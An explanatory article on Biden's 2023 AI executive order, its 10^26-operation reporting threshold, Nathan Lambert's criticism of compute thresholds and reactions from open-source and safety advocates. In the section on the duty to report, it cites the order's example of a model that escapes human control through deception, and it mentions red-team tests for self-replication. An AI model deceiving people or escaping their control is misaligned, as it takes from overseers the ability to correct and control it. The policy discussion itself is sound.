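# Nathan Lambert on Biden's 2023 AI Executive Order and Compute Thresholds

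## What the executive order required and how its compute threshold worked

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It covered subjects including immigration, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. For people who train AI models, the most important part was section 4.2, which required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) above which a legal duty applies. Governments use compute as a proxy for whether a model is dangerous, because danger is hard to measure and operations are easy to count.

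Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer, commented on the order that week. He built a team for this work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and in October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 post on his newsletter, Interconnects. The newsletter covers how developers train language models, particularly open ones. His short note on the order appeared there on 1 November 2023 in *Open LLM company playbook*, the same post in which he announced his move to Ai2.

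### The duty to report

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

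The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and has a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order's examples are a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities automatically, and one that escapes human control through deception. A model still meets the definition even if it has safeguards that keep ordinary users from these capabilities.

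Developers had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and how they protected those weights from theft. They had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. On a plain reading, a company that had not run such tests had no results to submit in the interim.

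Section 4.2 only required developers to report. They did not need a licence to train or release a model, or official approval for a release. A developer who crossed the threshold, filed the reports and published the model the next day would have complied. Many objections to compute thresholds concern heavier duties that other proposals tied to similar numbers, so less of the later criticism applies to the order itself.

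### The interim figures

The definition of a dual-use foundation model turns on what the model can do, and nobody can observe that before training it. Section 4.2(b) therefore told Commerce to define a set of technical conditions that would decide who had to report, and to update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce had done so, three figures applied:

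- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data;
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for a computing cluster housed in one data centre and networked at over 100 gigabits per second.

The first two figures are totals, and the cluster figure is a speed. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a movable decimal point, and a model's training compute is the number of these steps, however long they take. A cluster running at the full 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are well below a cluster's theoretical peak speed. At 40% of that peak, the same job would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore covered clusters on which a company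 could plausibly train a model above the threshold, and it applied to anyone who acquired or possessed one, including individuals.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order doesn't explain the gap, though concern about biological weapons recurs throughout section 4, and models of DNA or protein sequences tend to be far smaller than general language models.

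Biden also applied the 10^26 figure to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring these companies to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In the interim, a model met this description if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the size just described.

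### Open weights

Section 4.2 does not exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The duty to describe how a company protects its weights is an awkward fit for developers of these models, because they release their weights publicly.

Biden left that problem to section 4.6, which imposed no duty on developers. It described the public release of a dual-use foundation model's weights as a source of both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of the model's safeguards. It gave Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president. The consultation was to cover the risks of outsiders fine-tuning a model (training it further for their own ends) or removing its safeguards, the benefits for research, including safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory or international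 mechanisms that might manage both. Commerce's report did not recommend restricting open weights, but open-model developers could not know that in October 2023. For them, the section was a reason for concern but also a chance to argue their case.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good approximation:

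training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or word fragments. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for multilingual models, applies this standard approximation to a range of open models. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, it counts only the active ones. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token is therefore counted as using about a tenth of the compute of a dense model of the same total size trained on the same text.

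Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the open-weight models that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published the details. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This agrees with the training budget that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That budget is 38% of the threshold, so the general reporting rule did not cover the model. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

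OpenAI has never disclosed the corresponding numbers for GPT-4, its leading model when Biden signed the order. The published estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. Estimates for closed models deserve some caution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, which it describes as similar to GPT-4. But it inferred the number from benchmark scores and labels it low-precision.

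The table sets these two large models beside a pair of small open ones whose compute comes from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 21% |
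| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

The models that academic and non-profit groups can afford to train were far below the general threshold. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was much lower, and such a model would have exceeded it with the compute used to train Llama 3.2 3B.

Because a developer chooses N and D before training starts, it can calculate in advance whether a planned run will exceed the threshold. The formula is less helpful for computing outside the main run. The order refers only to the "quantity of computing power" used to train a model, and it contains no rule on whether to count later fine-tuning, abandoned runs, or computing used to generate artificial training data.

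### Where the number came from

The order offers no reason for choosing 10^26. The same number had appeared three months earlier, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out a case for regulating the most capable models. The paper's 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Sara Hooker, then at Cohere For AI, was among them, and a year later she published a detailed critique of compute thresholds. (A note on the first page warns that a listed author need not endorse every claim.)

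In an appendix on how a regulator might define the models it wants to cover, they discussed several options without making a definite recommendation. One was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. They argued that this test is simple and objective, that a developer can apply it before training, and that anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably also pay for compliance. They estimated that a run of this size would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone. They also proposed the figure as a floor, with a blanket exemption for models below it, to assure small and academic developers that the rules did not apply to them.

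The same appendix contains two objections that critics would later press. As algorithms improve, a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a dangerous model becomes more likely to fall below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula to compensate, much as some sums of money in US law rise with inflation. They also worried that someone could take an open model from below the threshold and train it further until its cumulative compute exceeded the threshold. They suggested possible minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. The lower end would have been 10^24 operations, less than Qwen3-8B used.

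Biden's order adopted neither remedy, although Commerce's power to update the figures left room for the first. It also stopped well short of the paper's wider programme, which included safety standards and possibly licences. The figure of 10^26 was circulating among AI governance researchers as a rough example before it became a legal trigger, but the shared number does not prove that the drafters took it from this paper.

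Some of those researchers were close to the drafting. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long advised the US government, had been central to the order's requirements for AI companies. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, published the same month, relayed the main findings. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. Many members of that movement regard an AI catastrophe as one of the gravest risks to humanity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in the Biden White House. Politico's report lent some support to Lambert's guess, made the week the order was signed, that AI safety advocates had written parts of the text.

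The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) gave more detail in a September letter to Matheny. According to the letter, Politico found that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, chiefly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also says that the order adopted all six recommendations from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott's Senate testimony six weeks before the signing. The letter is partisan and treats the order as a plan for censorship, so its reading of motives deserves little weight, but only the extent of RAND's involvement is in dispute. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND research centre, told VentureBeat that advising policymakers is RAND's ordinary work. He also pointed out that the provisions on securing model weights repeated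 commitments that companies had already made to the White House. Neither VentureBeat's account nor the letter connects RAND to the choice of 10^26.

### The unfinished rule and the revocation

Commerce did not propose a permanent version of the reporting duty until September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau placed it among its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which fits the requirement's modest legal character. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including their plans for the next six months, and then answered follow-up questions. After almost a year of rapid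 progress in AI, the bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 for training runs and 10^20 for clusters. It dropped the separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models and the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, and it raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

Commerce never finalized the rule, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

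Trump revoked the order just before the first publicly known model crossed its compute threshold. In Epoch AI's data, the earliest model with an estimated training compute above 10^26 is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Companies may have reported training runs before then, because the order also covered planned training. Trump has since partly returned to oversight. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release, as Scientific American reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. This sharing is voluntary, whereas Biden's order made reporting compulsory, but it gives officials access to a model before the public has it, which section 4.2 of Biden's order did not guarantee.

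## What Lambert said about the order and about thresholds, 2023 to 2025

In the week Biden signed the order, Lambert wrote only a few sentences about it and did not mention compute. He set out his objections to thresholds eight months later, when California was considering a bill that used the order's figure of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties to it. Most of his detailed criticism is about that bill, and only some of it applies to the order.

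### The note of November 2023

Lambert's post of 1 November was a guide for companies that hoped to build a business on releasing model weights. Near the end, he wrote that he generally agreed with the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which had called the order bold but "a bit of an experiment" whose effects remained to be seen. He added that the order did some things that should help openness and some that could hurt it, and that parts of it seemed "blatantly written by AI Safety folks", which was "not always bad". He said he might return to the subject soon, since the British government was about to hold its AI Safety Summit.

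He didn't name any provision on either side, and the note gives no evidence for guesses based on his later work.

The same Interconnects post linked to an interview in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of AI to hold back open competitors. Lambert thought Ng was describing "clear regulatory capture attempts", meaning efforts by established companies to shape rules that protect them from competition. Lambert did not say that corporate lobbying had produced the order, and he suspected that safety advocates had written parts of it.

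In the post, he also expected liability to be less of a problem for a company that released weights than for one that sold access to a model and a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI did. But by the following summer, he saw liability as the most serious threat to open models.

Two days after the post, Lambert discussed the order with the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert on their podcast, The Retort, in an episode called *Executive Orders, Safety Summits, and Open Letters, Oh My!*. The episode's page has a one-sentence description and no transcript. In the show notes for a later episode, on 10 November, the hosts linked to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that had used 10^26 as an example, and labelled it the "Frontier model risk paper that DC loves". On 22 December they linked to Politico's report on RAND's part in the order. Lambert had therefore come across both the paper and some support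 for his guess about authorship within two months of the signing.

### The case against thresholds, July 2024

The California bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced and the state Senate passed on 21 May 2024. Anjney Midha, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who opposed the bill, wrote in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that it covered models above certain compute and cost thresholds, required developers to certify a model before training it, and made them legally liable for what others did with it. His summary is hostile, but it matches Lambert's understanding of the bill.

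Lambert published *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* in Interconnects on 17 July, with a note that the views were his own and not his employer's. He credited Biden's order with making thresholds popular. On the origin of 10^26 he could offer only other people's guesses, which put it just above the level of GPT-4. (On the published estimate of GPT-4's compute, it is about five times that level.)

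Lambert accepted that models would probably keep growing, but he complained that a threshold "very poorly captures the dynamics of model capabilities to a user". He began with the difficulty of counting compute. Training runs use much less than a data centre's theoretical capacity in operations per second. If a run uses 40% of a cluster's capacity, an official who knows only the cluster's size and the run's length will overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5. The developer can instead calculate the total from parameters and training tokens, so counting is harder for a government checking a report than for the company filing it.

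He next raised distillation, in which a developer trains a model, often a small one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies with many users like small distilled models because they cost less to run. By the standard formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold, however capable the model that produced its training data. The company that trained the stronger model would still have to report it if it was large enough, but someone else who distilled it into a model this small would not have to report anything.

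Lambert then put himself in the position of a developer whose training compute the government restricts, and listed what he would do instead:

- He would spend more on inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers. A developer can, for example, have a model generate many answers and keep the best.
- He would train specialised models and network them in a system. Four models of 4 × 10^25 operations each add up to 1.6 × 10^26, yet none of them exceeds the threshold.
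- He would develop sparser and more efficient training methods. Mixture-of-experts models are one example.

He concluded that he trusted companies, "especially scrappy startups", to innovate more than he trusted a regulator to "nail a threshold correctly". He did not discuss revising the threshold, although Biden's order required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly.

Neither measure capped training compute, so the argument that developers would evade a threshold depends on how much of a burden crossing it would be. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid filing a report, though some might do so to avoid liability. Even if developers don't intend to evade a rule, they may move towards inference, linked models and sparse training because these are cheaper or better. Training compute would then become a worse proxy for capability under any rule that relies on it, including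 the order.

Lambert conceded that one change to SB 1047 made it "much more reasonable", though he thought many of the bill's problems remained. The bill had at first used only the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its sponsors later narrowed it to models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. Lambert didn't explain why he preferred this. By Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would at first have cost close to $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a run of that size would eventually cost less than the limit, and the bill would no longer cover it. The order had no cost test, so by Lambert's reasoning the California bill was better on this point.

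### What he feared for open developers

Lambert relayed two criticisms of the bill's effect on open models. One, which he called simple, was that large developers could afford to comply with more oversight but small ones could not. He described this as a common complaint about technology regulation. The bill's cost test already made the criticism much weaker, because any developer whose own model the bill covered had spent at least $100 million on training.

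Training OLMo 2, which Lambert's own laboratory, Ai2, released in November 2024, took about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. This estimate is based on Personal Learnings' *Interconnects*, a third-party annotated index of his newsletter, which gives the model's size as up to 13 billion parameters and its training data as 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

The criticism he called impactful was that a company that released the weights of a model above the threshold would be "in some manner" liable for harm from versions that other people made later. The company cannot recall the weights or supervise what people do with them, so Lambert expected organisations to become even more wary of releasing them. A rule that applied only to very large models could therefore still hurt small groups, because many of them build on models that larger companies give away. In June he had interviewed the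 policy writer Dean Ball about the bill for *Interviewing Dean Ball on AI policy*, an Interconnects podcast that included several minutes on fine-tuning.

Supporters of the bill disputed how much new liability it would create. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape it, argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on AI risk, that software companies had drawn the wrong lesson from websites' statutory immunity. In his view, the common law has no exemption for harm that a computer causes. If he is right, a developer that released weights carelessly already faced some legal risk. Lambert did not address this argument in July.

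Lambert also objected to how the word "model" might be defined. People who work with open models fine-tune a model and often run it on their own machines, whereas a product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines a main model with many others. Lambert thought that companies selling such systems could stretch the definition to suit themselves, while open developers would have to rebuild their tools and infrastructure around whatever definition the law adopted. He also thought that most of the harm from language models so far had probably come through closed systems, so open developers would carry a disproportionate share of the regulation while accounting for a minority of the use. He offered no data for this. He argued that the law should hold developers responsible only for "known harms native to the model" and should otherwise regulate the systems that deploy it.

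Lambert also worried that China could gain control of the open ecosystem if American rules discouraged American developers from releasing strong open-weight models. He argued that people will always want some open alternative, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were already releasing strong open-weight models. He called this outcome a regulatory "own goal" and considered it a bigger danger than Chinese infiltration of national laboratories.

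### Which objections apply to the order

Lambert did not separate his objections to thresholds from his objections to SB 1047, so readers can easily read them all as criticism of Biden's order. The order created no liability, and its reporting duty was much lighter than the bill's requirements. The table sorts his arguments by the terms of the two measures.

| Objection | Executive order | SB 1047 |
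|---|---|---|
| Training compute is hard to measure and tracks capability poorly | Applies | Applies |
| Developers will move compute elsewhere to avoid the rule | Weak, because they would avoid only a report | Stronger, because they would avoid liability |
| Small developers cannot afford to comply | Weak, because their models were far below 10^26 | Weak for their own models, because of the $100 million test |
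| Developers are liable for what others build on released weights | Does not apply | Applies |
| Rules on models miss the systems that companies sell | Applies, though the duty was only to report | Applies |
| Unelected officials decide which models developers must report | Applies, because Commerce was to set the conditions | Applies |

The last row comes from a sentence in which Lambert objected to officials choosing which models in training "should be reported to them". He was writing about California, but the sentence describes the order equally well. Commerce could replace the order's interim thresholds, so a developer below 10^26 could not be sure of staying outside the rule.

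### What he would regulate instead

Lambert thought that critics of regulation owed an answer to the question of what they would accept. He took a short list from Ng as his starting point and in July 2024 gave four proposals of his own:

- Governments should act against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual deepfakes, at the level of models, training data and distribution on social media.
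- Watermarks should identify human content, because AI content would soon be too plentiful to label reliably.
- Companies should have to store personal data safely and delete it on request. His example was a requirement in California that the facial recognition company Clearview AI delete people's data.
- Public investment should give researchers deliberate access to the most advanced models, and AI companies should not be the ones to choose the researchers.

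A reader commented under the Interconnects post that such rules looked impossible to enforce on someone who has the weights and does not use a company's service. The objection is fair for deleting personal data, because nobody can remove it from copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It is weaker against watermarks on human content, which do not require cooperation from anyone running a model, and against measures aimed at distribution.

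On 9 September he wrote in *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, also in Interconnects, that thresholds were "likely fading in relevance" because of the pushback against them. That month, the Commerce Department proposed keeping the order's 10^26 threshold. Lambert preferred to regulate applications until he saw more evidence that frontier models were meaningfully changing the risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. His disagreement with supporters of thresholds was therefore partly about facts, and new evidence could in principle settle it.

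The proposal was to require developers to publish a model specification, a document describing how they want a model to behave. Only OpenAI had released one at the time. Its Model Spec consisted of principles and examples, including cases on which people might disagree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would help show whether a behaviour was "a bug vs. a decision".

Lambert based his regulatory idea on the same distinction. A model can cause harm because its training failed, as when a user tricks it into ignoring its instructions, or because a user exploits a behaviour that the developer deliberately trained. A published specification would let an outsider tell these cases apart, and Lambert thought a laboratory could reasonably be more liable when the harmful behaviour was intended. He did not ask for a liability regime at the start, and considered auditing and transparency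 more useful than damages in early cases. He also thought companies could accept a requirement to publish a specification, because it would reveal little about their trade secrets and nothing about their training data.

A specification describes how developers intend a model to behave, but the model may not follow it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model with the help of written principles, and Lambert had similarly argued that publishing them would not be enough, because it was unclear whether the model's behaviour matched them. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* raises the same problem with specifications, and proposes that developers regularly publish evidence of how far their models follow their specifications. Lambert also conceded that rules on post-training, the stage at which developers prepare a trained model for use, could not cover everything forever, and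 he expected some regulation of the earlier stage, pretraining, to follow.

Lambert did not say which developers would have to publish a specification. Ball's 2025 draft federal bill, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require one from developers of widely used language models, measured by monthly active users. A separate duty to disclose safety practices would depend on annual spending on AI research and development. Neither test is based on the number of training operations. Ball, who had by then worked in the Trump administration, credited Lambert with writing "most often and eloquently" about specifications as a policy tool.

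### Defending part of the order, November 2024

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in autumn 2024, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed his reasons on a Lawfare podcast on 4 October. A month later Trump won the presidential election, and Lambert expected federal AI policy to start from scratch. On 13 November he argued in *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that one part of Biden's order, the National AI Research Resource, should survive.

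The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was a programme to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. The order required the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot within 90 days, and other agencies to report within 45 days on what they could contribute. Lambert had used credits from the pilot to pay for access to commercial models. He wrote that the amount was small but that NAIRR "was working", and that without it academic AI research could fall behind by months or years.

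He also preferred its design to a government language model. He had heard estimates that the government could raise a few billion dollars for AI resources without a major intervention. If officials spent that on training one model, he argued, most of the money would go to the chipmaker Nvidia and a few people would end up with the expertise.

He supported the programme but criticised its placement in the National Science Foundation, which had largely excluded the Department of Energy, the agency with the most relevant experience of running large computers. The programme also covered all of AI, though he thought governments most needed to understand language models, and he wanted its managers to say openly which projects deserved computing time. He expected the pilot to end on 1 January 2025, because the order had funded it only until then and a bill to continue it was stuck in committee.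 The pilot continued past that date, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included measures to build on it.

Elsewhere in the November Interconnects post, Lambert discussed a news story claiming that Chinese researchers were using an American open-weight model for military purposes. He dismissed it because the model was old and weak. He wanted regulators to ask whether the newest open models made possible anything that earlier models, open or closed, did not. This is a test of capability that does not refer to compute. He also warned that much early AI policy assumed large models behind a chat window, and that agents, which act on a user's behalf on a computer or online, would need a different approach.

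### "General uselessness", July 2025

Lambert made his harshest comment about thresholds in a parenthesis in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.*, his commentary of 23 July 2025 on the AI Action Plan. He had helped write Ai2's official submission on the plan and approved of the plan's support for open models. Biden's order, by contrast, had "little to say about open models", he wrote, beyond including them among those that needed "pre-release testing" if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. He added that this had led to much discussion of "the general uselessness of compute thresholds as a policy intervention". He had set out his arguments for this judgement a year earlier and did not repeat them.

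Lambert's account of the order is inaccurate. Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of red-team tests, but it did not require them to test a model before releasing it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* also describes the order as instructing companies to perform safety tests and share the results before release. Lambert's version makes the threshold look like a barrier to releasing open models, but crossing it only triggered reporting requirements.

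The order also covered open models more than Lambert acknowledged. Section 4.6 commissioned a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, and he later praised that report as "far more positive on open models".

Lambert accepted some uses of compute as a policy tool. According to the summary of a February 2025 post in Personal Learnings, he argued that American export controls should target compute and not model weights. Restricting chip sales limits how much computing a rival country can do overall. It does not involve the use of compute he objected to, which was judging how dangerous a particular model is from the number of operations in its training.

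## How other open-source advocates and safety advocates received the order

Many who wrote about the order at greater length than Lambert discussed its compute threshold. Some prominent advocates of open models welcomed the order, while others expected it to crush such models.

### Cautious approval from advocates of openness

The day after the signing, AI Snake Oil published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the post that Lambert quoted. In it, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, researchers at Princeton and Stanford, sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups and looked for each in the order. They thought the order was good news on balance, mainly because it required no licences and created no liability. They believed that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights.

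They did not think the reporting duty was a "deal breaker" for open models, because every open model at the time was well below 10^26 operations. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the PyTorch software that many developers use for training, made the same point in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On the Executive Order*. Chintala put the threshold about two orders of magnitude above a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model. By the standard formula, training such a model takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. (Chintala's own total was about 5 × 10^24, which is too high but still only 5%.)

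Narayanan and colleagues were less confident in the threshold, doubting that compute "or any other predetermined criterion" could predict how risky a particular model would be. Anyone can cheaply fine-tune an open model to behave very differently, and the order would not require them to report the result. The group saw more value in the reports taken together, which could help officials understand risks across the industry. The government might use its register of models as a first step towards licensing, or for purposes more compatible with openness.

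They warned that the field might split into two tiers if reporting became a burden, with some companies training models of any size and others keeping theirs just below the threshold. They doubted that the rule would do much to encourage efficient training, because efficiency already saves developers so much money. This is a reason against applying Lambert's later argument about evasion to the order.

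Their doubts about compute resemble those Lambert published in July 2024, but his earlier note endorsed only their wait-and-see conclusion. He also differed from them on public funding. They wanted a large collaborative project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to build open models that could compete with commercial ones, but in November 2024 he argued against spending public money on a single government model.

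Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out the same week as the order but does not mention it or compute. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that governments rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

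The text has 1,821 signatories, 82 of whom are named below it. Lambert is not among those 82, but he may have signed. The named signatories include Luca Soldaini, his colleague at Ai2, and Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which Lambert had just left.

A week later, two of the signatories, Surman and François, gave their opinion of the order itself in *A Third Way on AI*. They found "encouraging elements" in it, including its attention to present harms and its call for the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition. They also welcomed the consultation on open weights, which they hoped would lead to a more careful policy. They saw the major threat as coming from people who used the fear of human extinction to propose shutting down open-source AI, which the order did not propose. Lambert held a similar view, that the order could both help and hurt openness, but he was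 a little more wary of the text.

### The letter to Biden

Investors, academics and startup founders were more hostile in an open letter to Biden on 3 November. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent it, according to the Press Herald. The signatories included Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French open-weight model developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Mensch had also signed the Mozilla statement.

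They objected to the term "dual-use foundation model", which they considered so broad and vague that it would impose unduly burdensome reporting on small companies, according to Le's *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, an article for a law journal at the University of Minnesota. McNamara, an engineer who signed the letter, adds the security argument in his post *Open Source AI* (2023) that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, whereas flaws in closed models may stay hidden. He also says that the signatories wanted to keep talking to the administration.

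Open-source advocates' objection was stronger than it looks from the 10^26 threshold, because the Commerce Department could replace that figure. The order's underlying definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Few startups have compliance staff, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, expected a reporting requirement to make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

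The interim rule did not cover small companies' models, and Mowshowitz asked critics to name any part of the required report that would be hard to produce. The signatories' case therefore depended on what Commerce would do next. In September 2024, Commerce proposed keeping the compute threshold.

Lambert published his note two days before the letter. He first mentioned the cost to small developers in July 2024, while writing about California's bill.

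### Andrew Ng and Steven Sinofsky on regulatory capture

Le quotes Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, as saying he was "quite concerned about the reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Ng feared that exaggerating AI's dangers would lead to reporting and licensing rules that would "crush open source". The order contained no licensing rules, so he was partly predicting future ones. He told the Press Herald that large companies' lobbyists might shape regulation in ways that hurt smaller rivals, and that fears of extinction gave governments an excuse to pass it.

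Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology. In *Keep Open Source Free* (2023), a November letter to his readers, he urged governments not to pass rules that would stifle open-source development. Under his approach, a law might set standards for a medical chatbot without restricting the language model it runs on.

Lambert agreed with Ng about regulatory capture in general, but he did not make the charge against the order.

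Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in his Hardcore Software essay *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He argued that if the government had regulated databases when they were new, IBM would have helped write the rules, and everyone else would have had to keep their databases small or accept burdens no startup could manage. He thought the order would have a similar effect. It named 29 senior officials who would have a part in regulating AI, and he believed only the largest companies could deal with so many departments.

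Sinofsky found the compute threshold absurd because programmers often have to rebuild systems after a hard-coded limit becomes obsolete. He imagined a regulator who noticed that early spreadsheets had only 255 rows and concluded that larger ones would be too complex for people to understand, when the limit actually came from the 8-bit integers that computers then used. He expected programmers to find ways around any fixed limit, so it would only push innovation in another direction. Lambert used a similar argument in 2024. Neither man discussed Commerce's duty to update the figures.

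He had little evidence that large companies had chosen the threshold. He admitted that he had "no idea" where the numbers came from, and guessed that people testifying before Congress had proposed them because the numbers would not interfere with their own plans. The White House met the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, as Le points out, and obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July. Large companies therefore had access, but the documented help with drafting came from RAND. The threshold would have been an odd way to hold back small rivals, because the leading companies would be the first to cross it.

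Sinofsky noted that Trump and Biden had each reversed some of their predecessor's orders on their first day in office, and he thought such instability was a disaster for innovation. He was right about the instability, as Trump revoked this order on the first day of his second term.

Sinofsky blamed the order's text on the influence of both established companies and "technology doomsayers" who had won over the White House. Lambert also suspected that safety advocates had influenced it, but this alarmed him less.

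### The case for the threshold

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, believes that advanced AI could kill everyone. He read the whole order, almost 20,000 words, and found that it mostly demanded reports, largely from within the government. He called the reporting duty for large models "the biggest game in the whole document". Sinofsky, who drew the opposite conclusions from the order, recommended Mowshowitz's summary in Hardcore Software to readers who wanted a section-by-section account.

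Mowshowitz knew of no workable alternative to compute. He didn't think governments could rely on regulating applications, as Ng proposed, once a sufficiently capable model was public. People would modify it and use it for anything it could do, whatever the law said. To enforce such rules, officials would have to monitor how people used every capable general model. Training a very large model takes a lot of computing power in one place, so a government that targeted training would have far fewer places to watch.

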